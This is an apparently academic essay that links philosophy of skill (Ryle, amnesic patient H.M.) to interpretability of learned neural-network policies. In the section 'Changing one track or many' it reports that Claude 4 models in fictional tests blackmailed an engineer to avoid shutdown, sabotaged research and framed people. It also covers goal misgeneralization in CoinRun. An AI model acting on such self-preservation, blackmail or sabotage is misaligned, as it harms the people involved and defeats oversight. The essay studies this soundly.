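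Stanley and Krakauer are clearly right that skill at tennis depends on knowledge. A player who forgot the rules, the strokes and her opponent's habits every night would play badly, however steady her arm was. Mirror tracing is unusual because an experimenter can supply nearly all the facts it requires in a sentence or two. We therefore can't infer from H.M.'s success at it that skills in general are independent of knowledge.

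Stanley and Krakauer's reply is less convincing about H.M. himself. He heard the same instructions on the first day as on the third, so the instructions can't explain why he did better on the third. He was told what to draw, but not which way to move his hand when the mirror reversed what he saw. Stanley and Krakauer therefore have to attribute the whole improvement to acuity and say that it made no difference to whether he knew how to do the task. But H.M. seems to have learned how to do something, and getting stronger is not enough for that. This counts against treating acuity like a weightlifter's strength, which is no part of her skill.

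It is also doubtful that the improvement was in acuity. In *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, a review that Krakauer also co-wrote, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024) discuss experiments with a similar task, in which people steer a cursor that moves as if in a mirror. When participants say before each movement where they intend to aim, the aims they report account for more than 90% of what they learn. They also need a long time to plan each movement, and do worse if they have to do a second task at the same time. So people get better at this task mainly by working out where to aim, and only slightly by unconscious adjustment.

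These participants had normal memories, but Tsay and colleagues suggest that H.M. may also have worked out a strategy, starting afresh in each session. That would support the intellectualist, since a strategy is something like a known fact about where to aim. But fresh strategies can't fully explain his skill, because he also retained it overnight and, in the later study, for nearly a year. Something he could not recall must have lasted. Tsay and colleagues allow that when a strategy is completely stored in long-term memory, a person may no longer be able to put it into words or control it deliberately. If this happened in H.M., what he kept may have started as knowledge of a fact, and it is hard to say whether it was still knowledge the next morning.

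### Is there intelligence in the movement itself?

Stanley and Krakauer attribute the intelligence of a skilled action to the agent's knowledge, and treat the fine control of her movements as a lower-level process that carries out the action. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that this account makes skill depend on knowledge only by first treating the two as separate.

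Ellen Fridland develops a fuller objection in "Skill and motor control" (2017). She argues that motor control is intelligent "all the way down", because the small adjustments a skilled person makes are sensitive to what that person is trying to do. Suppose a tennis player prepares to hit a drop shot and the ball bounces slightly higher than she expected. Her wrist adjusts in a way that is right for a drop shot but would have been wrong for a drive. An expert differs from a competent player largely in adjustments like this, so a theory of skill that treats them as no more intelligent than a reflex leaves out much of what it was supposed to explain.

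In "Embodied savoir-faire" (2017), Neil Levy agrees with intellectualists that knowing how usually requires knowledge of facts, but argues that it also requires *motor representations*, which are states of the motor system that specify a movement and its outcome. These are more than dispositions to move, because they represent something and can be inaccurate. But they don't have the form of a proposition, so Levy concludes that knowledge of a proposition is not enough for knowing how.

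Carlotta Pavese responds by bringing motor representations into the intellectualist theory. The executable instructions in her account of practical thinking can then be commands in the motor system. She holds that these are *non-conceptual*, meaning that a person can have them without the concepts needed to describe what they represent. A tennis player may have no idea of the angle of her wrist, although her motor system specifies it. On this view, a swimmer still knows a fact about her stroke, but she couldn't think of the stroke practically without the right motor representations.

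Pavese and Levy agree on most of what goes on inside the swimmer. They disagree about whether the motor representation is part of how she grasps a fact or something she needs in addition to grasping it. No experiment on H.M. seems likely to decide this, since both can say that practice at the mirror changed his motor representations. The answer depends on how much a state can differ from an ordinary belief and still count as knowledge of a proposition. Both posit internal states that cause skilled movement, whereas Ryle thought we make no such claim when we call someone a good swimmer.

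### Stopping the film

A skilled player can also tell more than a beginner from an opponent's movements. Sport scientists measure this by hiding part of the action. In 1978, C. M. Jones and T. R. Miles showed people film of tennis serves and asked where each ball would land. They stopped the film 336 milliseconds after the racket met the ball, 126 milliseconds after, or 42 milliseconds before. Tennis coaches did better than novices when the film stopped early, and did better than chance even when it stopped before the racket met the ball.

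The cricket research that Stanley and Williamson rely on includes a 2006 study by Sean Müller, Bruce Abernethy and Damian Farrow. They showed films of bowlers to batsmen at three levels of skill, stopping the films at different moments and masking particular parts of the bowler's body. The batsmen had to predict the type of delivery and how far down the pitch the ball would bounce. The highly skilled batsmen used the same cues as the others, but only they could also use certain earlier cues, especially from the bowler's hand and arm.

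Nobody had to hit anything in these experiments, so they show that experts have more than well-trained muscles. But even if the better batsmen *knew* earlier where the ball was going, the results don't show how they knew. One batsman might rely on a rule about the bowler's wrist, while another might just see the delivery as short. Stanley and Krakauer themselves deny that perceptual ability is a kind of knowledge, although it produces knowledge. They cite an experiment in which people became better at judging the direction of moving dots after training with motion too faint for them to notice. If a batsman's eye for a delivery is partly like that, part of what he retains between matches is not knowledge of facts, even if it regularly gives him such knowledge.

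### Are there really two systems?

Recent work has made the division between the two memory systems less clear. *The Hippocampus Preorders Movements for Skilled Action Sequences* (2024), a brain-imaging study, suggests that the hippocampus puts well-trained movements in order before people make them. *Hippocampal Ripples during Offline Periods Predict Human Motor Sequence Learning* (2025) used electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients who were learning to type a sequence. Brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus became more frequent while the patients rested between blocks of typing, and closely tracked their improvement.

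These studies show that the hippocampus is active when people learn or use a motor skill, but not that they need it. Testing that requires studying people with hippocampal damage, and *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* (2024) notes that the evidence from these patients doesn't fit easily with that from brain imaging. In several earlier experiments, people with amnesia learned sequences of key presses despite hippocampal damage. This may be because the hippocampus matters after practice rather than during it. *Investigating the Effects of Seizures on Procedural Memory Performance* describes a study by Schapiro and colleagues in which amnesic patients learned a motor sequence about as well as other people, but consolidating it afterwards required an intact hippocampus.

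At least in mice, skills can consolidate without the hippocampus. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in the right order, which took them nearly 2,000 trials on average to learn. Lights guided the mice at first, but later they had to remember the order. When the researchers damaged the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, the mice could still learn to follow the lights but had trouble learning to perform the sequence from memory. In healthy mice, cells in this region fired during sleep in much the same order as they had during the task, and this *replay* predicted later improvement. Replay continued after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus on both sides of the brain.

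There is still good evidence for more than one memory system, but these systems probably work together in most human skills. This fits Stanley and Krakauer's claim that tennis draws on both facts and practised movements. It does not support the idea that each system corresponds to a philosopher's category, with knowing how in one part of the brain and knowing that in another.

### From brains to knowing how

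These experiments greatly strengthen the case that people's skills have causal bases. After Scoville's operation, H.M. couldn't remember practising but still improved, while mice with damage to the striatum could follow lights but couldn't perform well from memory. These results would be very surprising if skills were bare dispositions. They also suggest that we shouldn't expect everything a skilled person can do to have the same basis. It is harder to tell from such experiments whether the bases are categorical, because an injury that destroys nerve cells destroys both their arrangement and their readiness to fire.

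None of this shows that "knows how" *means* having such a basis. Milner could tell from H.M.'s pencil lines that he had learned to trace the star, and she didn't need to know which part of his brain had changed.

We also can't infer that a creature needs these structures to know how to do something. Milner, Squire and Kandel point out that many invertebrates have no hippocampus but still learn in simple ways, such as by conditioning. Block's Martians might learn to trace the star with a single memory system that stored facts and movements together. To show that they didn't know how to trace it, we would need an argument that their kind of processing doesn't count, and studies of human patients can't provide one.

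## How far can a learned policy be explained by its behaviour alone?

A trained neural network has no hippocampus, but it may play a game or answer questions very well. What it gets from training is a *learned policy*, which is a function from what a system observes to what it does, or to the probabilities of what it does. Researchers write a policy as

π(*a*|*s*)

A policy gives the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. In a video game, *s* is the picture on the screen and *a* is a button press. For a language model, *s* is the text so far and *a* is the next piece of text. If earlier events matter, *s* has to include them. For this reason, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines a policy over whole histories of situations and actions.

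The network computes these probabilities from its *weights*, numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make actions that did better than expected more probable. A network can also learn from examples, and the algorithm then makes the responses in those examples more probable. When training ends, the weights and the policy stop changing.

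Armstrong had to argue that brittle glass has a basis for its brittleness, but a network's policy needs no such argument, because the network's makers have its weights in a file. It is still an open question whether we must describe those weights to explain what the network does. Describing the policy doesn't describe the weights, because a policy specifies only what the network would do in each situation, and two networks with different weights can have the same policy.

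Describing a policy by its goal leaves out even more. Cifuentes imagines five places in a row, where stepping outward from either end leads straight back to the middle. One policy returns to the middle by always walking inwards, while another takes the shortcuts at the ends. Both policies have the goal of being in the middle, and many different networks could compute each one.

Having a network's weights does not by itself explain its policy. Anyone with a copy of the network can show it a picture and see which button it presses, without understanding any of the weights. This predicts very reliably what the original will do, but only by observing the same behaviour in advance.

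### The Rylean case

A follower of Ryle can treat "this network is trying to reach the coin" as an inference-ticket, much like "John Doe knows French". It entitles us to predict what the network will do on screens it has not encountered, and to explain why it jumped when it did, and we can do both without describing its weights.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, defend a similar view, that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks. They deny that it is a mechanism. Mechanisms differ whenever their parts or causal organisation differ, but people's brains vary, sometimes dramatically, without matching differences in intelligence, and a person and an animal may be equally intelligent at some task. They also think the disposition belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, just as a battery, a wire and a socket have the disposition to light bulbs when connected,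 though none of them has it alone.

This repeats the argument about the glass and the china cup. It is a good reason not to identify a skill with one mechanism, but it doesn't show that we can explain everything a particular system does without describing its mechanism. Barack and Jaegle themselves hold that dispositions are grounded in the causal powers of systems.

The Rylean also needs a way to tell when an ascription is wrong. If "it is trying to reach the coin" were compatible with any behaviour, it could not be used to predict what the policy will do.

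### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right. Obstacles in between kill the character on contact, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates as many new levels as researchers want, so a policy can't do well just by memorising a few.

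Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. At least two dispositions, to go to the coin and to go to the right, would have led the agent to the same place in every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent's competence carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

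Counting coins would have been a poor way to find out whether the agent was looking for them. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even that small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Ryle's spectators similarly allowed for luck when they watched a drunkard play chess.

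In training, the coin always lay beside a wall, so the agent could still have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The training method also gives the network a second output, called the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from this estimate would have predicted that the agent would stop there. Behaviour was therefore a better guide than this internal signal, although another internal signal might have led to the right prediction.

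Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell from behaviour whether a system has a goal at all. They ask how probable its path would be if it were pursuing some goal or other, and how probable if it were following an arbitrary fixed policy. If *τ* is the path, the system counts as goal-directed when

*p*(*τ* | some goal) > *p*(*τ* | some arbitrary policy)

In a test on a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the place where the target used to be. The probability was only about 0.07 for a path produced by a policy that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Ryle's contrast between training and drill can therefore be measured from movements alone, at least in a grid. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

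Saying that the agent passed the coin because it was disposed to go right is like saying that the glass broke because it was brittle. It explains this run, but not how the agent came to have the disposition, which we can look for in its training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier to learn, and they found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that could find coins anywhere. An account of the training explains more than naming the disposition does, without describing particular weights.

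The behavioural method is limited because a test separates only the possibilities someone has thought of. The permeable wall test ruled out "it goes to the wall", but an agent that has gone right on every screen so far might do something else on a kind of screen nobody has designed yet.

### A model of the world from first moves

An agent's behaviour can sometimes reveal much more than its goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that we can learn how an environment works from an agent's policy if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks.

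The analysis assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions to choose from. The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Its policy is deterministic and takes the history so far and a goal as inputs. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent also has a maximum failure rate δ, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have.

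Suppose a robot that tries to cross a patch of ice succeeds seven times in ten on average. We don't know this figure, but we can give the robot a goal with two options. It can flash a red light and then get across at most *k* times in ten attempts, or flash a green light and then get across more than *k* times. A competent robot will choose the option more likely to succeed.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* crossings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
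|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The robot switches from green to red when *k* goes from 6 to 7, so its chance of crossing must be roughly 0.7. We can work this out from its first moves, without watching it cross. This works even if the robot is imperfect. If its failure rate is at most 10%, choosing the wrong light would put it over that limit in every row of the table. By asking similar questions about every state and action, we can recover all the probabilities that govern the environment. Richens and colleagues call the result a *world model*.

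Their theorem limits how far the estimate *p̂* can be from the true probability *p*:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can pursue longer sequences of sub-goals. If *p* is one half, δ is 10% and *n* is 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. Making it ten times as accurate takes about a hundred times as many sub-goals. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if δ is below 1 and its goals are long enough. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, since an error of 0.01 is small when the true probability is 0.5 but is ten times the true probability when that is 0.001.

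The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be perfect at such goals while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. If the robot only has to pick the action most likely to get it across on the next attempt, it picks the same action whether that action works 70% of the time or 90%.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Later work relaxes the assumptions. Cifuentes extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models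 in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also cover partly observed environments, provided the agent can restart from the beginning.

### An inner model or a rich disposition?

Richens and colleagues' method uses only the agent's policy, although the paper's title suggests that they have found something inside the agent. Any two networks with the same policy therefore yield the same world model, however different their weights are. A robot that worked out the odds before choosing a light would yield the same model as one with a stored list that read "green up to 6, red from 7". Likewise, the theorem can't distinguish Vera, who works out her moves in the rook ending, from Tomas, who looks his up.

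Such a list could be far shorter than the impossibly long one in Block's conversation machine. The proof needs only a small family of goals, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives its approximate size as the goal depth *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, five actions and goals of depth 50, that is about 100,000 goals, and a phone could easily store a first move for each. A list covering *every* goal of that depth would be much longer, because the number of possible goals grows far faster than the size of this family.

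Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use a stricter definition, under which a network has a world model only if some simple function maps its internal states to a simplified description of the world. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that whether language models have world models is still in dispute. This is partly because people who use the phrase may be asking about behaviour or about internal structure.

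The theorem does more than redescribe behaviour. Economists and philosophers have long known how to assign beliefs and desires to an agent so that it acts *as if* it were pursuing those desires based on those beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that one can do this even for a policy that picks its actions at random, and that it tells us nothing about the agent's surroundings. Their own method recovers the real probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds. A robot on slipperier ice would have to choose differently to be as successful, so something in the robot has to vary with the ice.

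Nayebi makes this point precise for agents that see only part of their environment. If two histories end in the same observation but require clearly different bets about what comes next, a successful agent can't be in the same memory state after both. As with the two glasses on the shelf, if one agent would act differently at two times, something in the agent must differ between them. But this reasoning doesn't establish what form the difference takes, and a list with separate entries for the two histories would satisfy the requirement.

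A Rylean can accept the theorem. It shows that some ways of acting are so demanding that they carry detailed information about the world, but not how the agent stores that information.

### Planets without gravity

A model that accurately predicts the next state may still lack what we would call an understanding of it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data, and accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

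Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits very well, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested which of the two the network resembled by training it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that already tracked masses and distances should have needed very few examples.

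The network predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best fitted the sizes of the predicted forces, and got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of these laws, the force did not depend on distance at all. When they repeated the search with a predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

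Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predicted legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept little more information about the position than it needed to determine which moves were legal.

Neither result contradicts Richens and colleagues' theorem, which is about agents that pursue goals. The model the theorem recovers consists of the probabilities of what happens next, which the orbit network already predicted extremely well without needing masses or forces. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

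Vafa and colleagues reached their conclusion without examining the network's weights, which seems to support the Rylean view. They compare their approach to the way scientists reveal their theories through what they infer from a few new observations. Ryle also counted learning from new cases as a sign of skill, and Ida, the phrasebook learner, differed from Omar in this respect.

But this evidence isn't about the network's original policy, because the extra training changed the weights. Two networks with exactly the same policy can respond differently to the same training if their weights differ, so π(*a*|*s*) leaves out how a network is disposed to change. We can compare the extra training to a lesson, in which case the result is more behaviour, or to brain surgery, since an algorithm alters the weights directly. The lesson seems the better comparison to me, because the algorithm uses only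 examples of the new task and nobody has to know what any weight does. But a Rylean who accepts that comparison has to explain the network by more than its policy.

Vafa and colleagues' test also didn't show *why* the network had missed Newton's law. To find out, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined its internal workings in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own unrelated code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute gravity. Liu and colleagues then trained similar networks on continuous coordinates with some added noise. Networks that could use a long stretch of the orbit fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while those limited to the last few positions came to represent forces. The failure was therefore due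 to this network's design, not to a general inability of such networks to find Newton's law.

### Changing one track or many

Going to a coin is a simpler disposition than honesty, which is multi-track and shows in what someone says, refuses, admits and advises. A company that wants an honest language model would like training to change all of these behaviours at once.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of further training, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three such tests. The sizes below are in millions of tokens, which are short pieces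 of text.

| Further training | Size | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

In the last row, the model was never trained to act in a dilemma itself. It only advised people who could get what they wanted by breaking a rule or evading oversight. This worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its conduct. Training on cases like the tests improved results on those tests but not on audits that the training didn't resemble. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved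 far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

As with CoinRun, two dispositions fitted the same results. A model that has only learned to behave well in stories about blackmail gets the same score on a blackmail test as a model that behaves well generally, so we have to try something else to tell them apart. Ryle would have expected this. On his account, one kind of performance is never enough to show that someone has a many-sided disposition, and we can't draw the same inferences about a model that behaves well only in the tests as about one that behaves well generally.

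Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught the model ethical reasoning and not just the right answers. There is some evidence for this. Before training on the advice, they had Claude rewrite it to fit Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. When they skipped this step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. But the reasons in the advice are explanations that the model writes for a user, and it could learn to write good explanations without those explanations being what keeps it from blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

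The way the effects of training spread to other behaviour is a clue to what is inside the model. Evans inferred that a single state lay behind Omar's understanding of ten sentences, partly because learning from some of them helped him with the others. Similarly, if training a model to advise people about their dilemmas changes what it does in its own, the two kinds of behaviour probably share a cause. We can infer from behaviour that this cause exists and roughly which kinds of behaviour it affects, but not whether it will still operate in a situation unlike any that anyone has tried. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm.

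## What does looking inside a learned policy add to the explanation?

Researchers can record every number a network computes between its input and its output. These numbers are the network's *activations*, and unlike its weights, they differ from one input to the next. Researchers can also change some activations and run the network again on the same input, whereas nobody can rerun John Doe's morning with a few of his nerve cells set differently.

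Researchers have two main tools for studying a learned policy's activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as which way a player will move next. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output.

If a probe can accurately predict something from a network's activations, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, we can infer from the calluses on a violinist's fingertips that she plays, but she would still know how to play without them. The probe might also be calculating much of the answer itself from other information in the activations. An intervention tests causes directly, because it changes some activations and leaves the network and its input otherwise the same. If the output also changes, the altered activations made a difference to it.

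### Pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Nobody had given it a model of the game or a method of planning, but it behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more puzzles if it had to stand still for a few steps first.

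A large collection of habits might produce the same behaviour as planning. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence, so they looked for plans inside the agent.

The network has three layers, and each layer has 32 activations for every square of the grid. One set of probes guessed whether the agent would step onto a square later in the game, and from which direction. Another guessed whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer *k*, a probe has a list of 32 weights, *w*ₖ. It multiplies them by the square's activations, *g*, and adds up the results:

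score for *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. These probes did far better than control probes that were given the board instead of the activations, so the network had apparently computed much of its route in advance. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Early in a game, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a path that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the paths predicted its later moves more and more accurately.

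Bush and colleagues then used the same weights to change the agent's activations. Adding *w*ₖ to a square's activations always raises the probe's score for *k*, because the increase is *w*ₖ · *w*ₖ, which is positive. So the test was whether the agent moved differently. They used 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long path. Without edits, the agent chose the short path. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares along the short path and the weights for a single direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level using the long path.

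| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random edit | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits were of similar size but came from untrained probes. They sometimes worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can make the agent leave it, and their success varied widely between probes. But edits from the trained probes did better in every case. The researchers had also written only the first direction of the long path, so the network had to supply the rest.

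In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler code in another network of the same design. The network's activations are grouped into 96 *channels*, each with one activation per square. In many of these channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of a route. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%.

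Editing the channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing with probes. For channels that hold the agent's own route, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. So even a probe good enough to steer an agent may mix causes of its behavior with by-products.

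### The checkmate that got away

Before the Sokoban studies, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The engine normally searches through many lines of play, but they studied only its network, which takes a position and outputs a move without that search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't.

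Their main intervention was *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected which move was best. Then they ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for one square, in one layer, from the altered board into the run on the original. In the middle layers, the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply mattered unusually much, even though it could still be empty. Patching that square in layer 10 typically lowered the odds of the correct move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares would have reduced it only to about 37%.

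They also found a single number that controls how much information passes from that square to the square of the immediate move. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of this kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one to zero had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could read the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

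Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs that the network looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The network also considers alternatives. When two first moves were about equally good, disturbing the follow-up to one of them often made the network more likely to choose the other. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network's choice depended on them, so it may carry this information without using it directly. Cruz concedes that these methods can't settle whether the network truly plans or is a sophisticated pattern matcher.

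Even if the network does plan, it may not play the move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer, but another move ranked first at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, almost half of which end in checkmate.

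When they repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as usual. But 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. The engine's training procedure would have put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move had these positions come up, so it did not cause the failure. The network seems to have learned to prefer safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles.

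Someone who had discovered only the look-ahead would have expected the network to deliver these checkmates. Watching it play would have corrected the mistake. A mechanism inside a network explains what the network does only if we also know what happens to its results.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Researchers can work out what to look for from the rules of chess and Sokoban, but it is less obvious what to look for in a language model that can answer questions about Paris. Budding suggests looking for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which requires a single mechanism behind all the responses that fit a rule. The philosopher W. V. Quine had objected to the idea of tacit rules because many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so we can't tell which set guides it. Budding replies that we can find out by intervening on the model. If one mechanism produces many answers, changing it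 should change all of them, whereas changing one memorised answer should leave the others as they were.

Davies doubted that neural networks could have such mechanisms. The word "coffee" may produce one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared feature for a single mechanism to respond to. Budding thinks this requirement is too strict. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. This similarity could be enough for the same mechanism to process related sentences, even if no feature is exactly the same in all of them.

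As evidence that this happens, Budding cites experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They edited the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to other sentences about the tower and mostly didn't affect other subjects. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model generated text in which people walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. A model that had learned its sentences one by one, like Ida with her phrasebook, should not behave like this. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, since some edits failed to spread to related sentences and others affected unrelated ones.

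Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by *causal tracing*. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time and noted which ones brought back the right answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the places tracing identifies are the best places to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight language model, already completed correctly.

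Tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to layer 6 nearly always succeeded, even though tracing placed many of the facts well before or after it. Tracing was hardly more helpful for erasing facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude that where the information is and where to intervene are separate questions.

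Budding accepts that tracing may miss the mechanisms that matter, or that they may extend over several layers. But the result also weakens the argument from editing, because an edit adds something new to the network. If the new piece affects every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, those sentences pass through a common point, but the model's original answer, "Paris", need not have had a single source there. The rewordings in Meng's dataset also always kept the subject's name, so the common point might be little more than the model's response to the words "Eiffel Tower". That would still make the model more like Omar, who has one state for each name, than like Ida, but it isn't yet good evidence that we have found what the model knows.

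Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, revisit an earlier experiment that used probes to pick out 16 of a language model's 1,024 *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. Adjusting these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while similar adjustments to random heads often did nothing, which seemed to be good evidence that the 16 heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible adjustment at each place, 16 random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as retraining the model for truthfulness. They then tried 24 heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own.

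*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) reports that related facts often lie close together in a model. Its evidence is that locating about a quarter of the facts in a dataset was enough for effective editing. But we would expect the same result if the location of an edit hardly mattered.

### What can we predict and change?

These criticisms are less damaging to the Sokoban research. Wang and Veitch's adjustments worked almost anywhere because the adjustments were trained to produce the desired behaviour. Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to read the agent's plans in ordinary games, which fixed in advance what they had to write into the activations to change a plan. The success of their edits is therefore good evidence about what the activations represent. It isn't evidence that the plan is in a single place, since the edits worked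 in all three layers.

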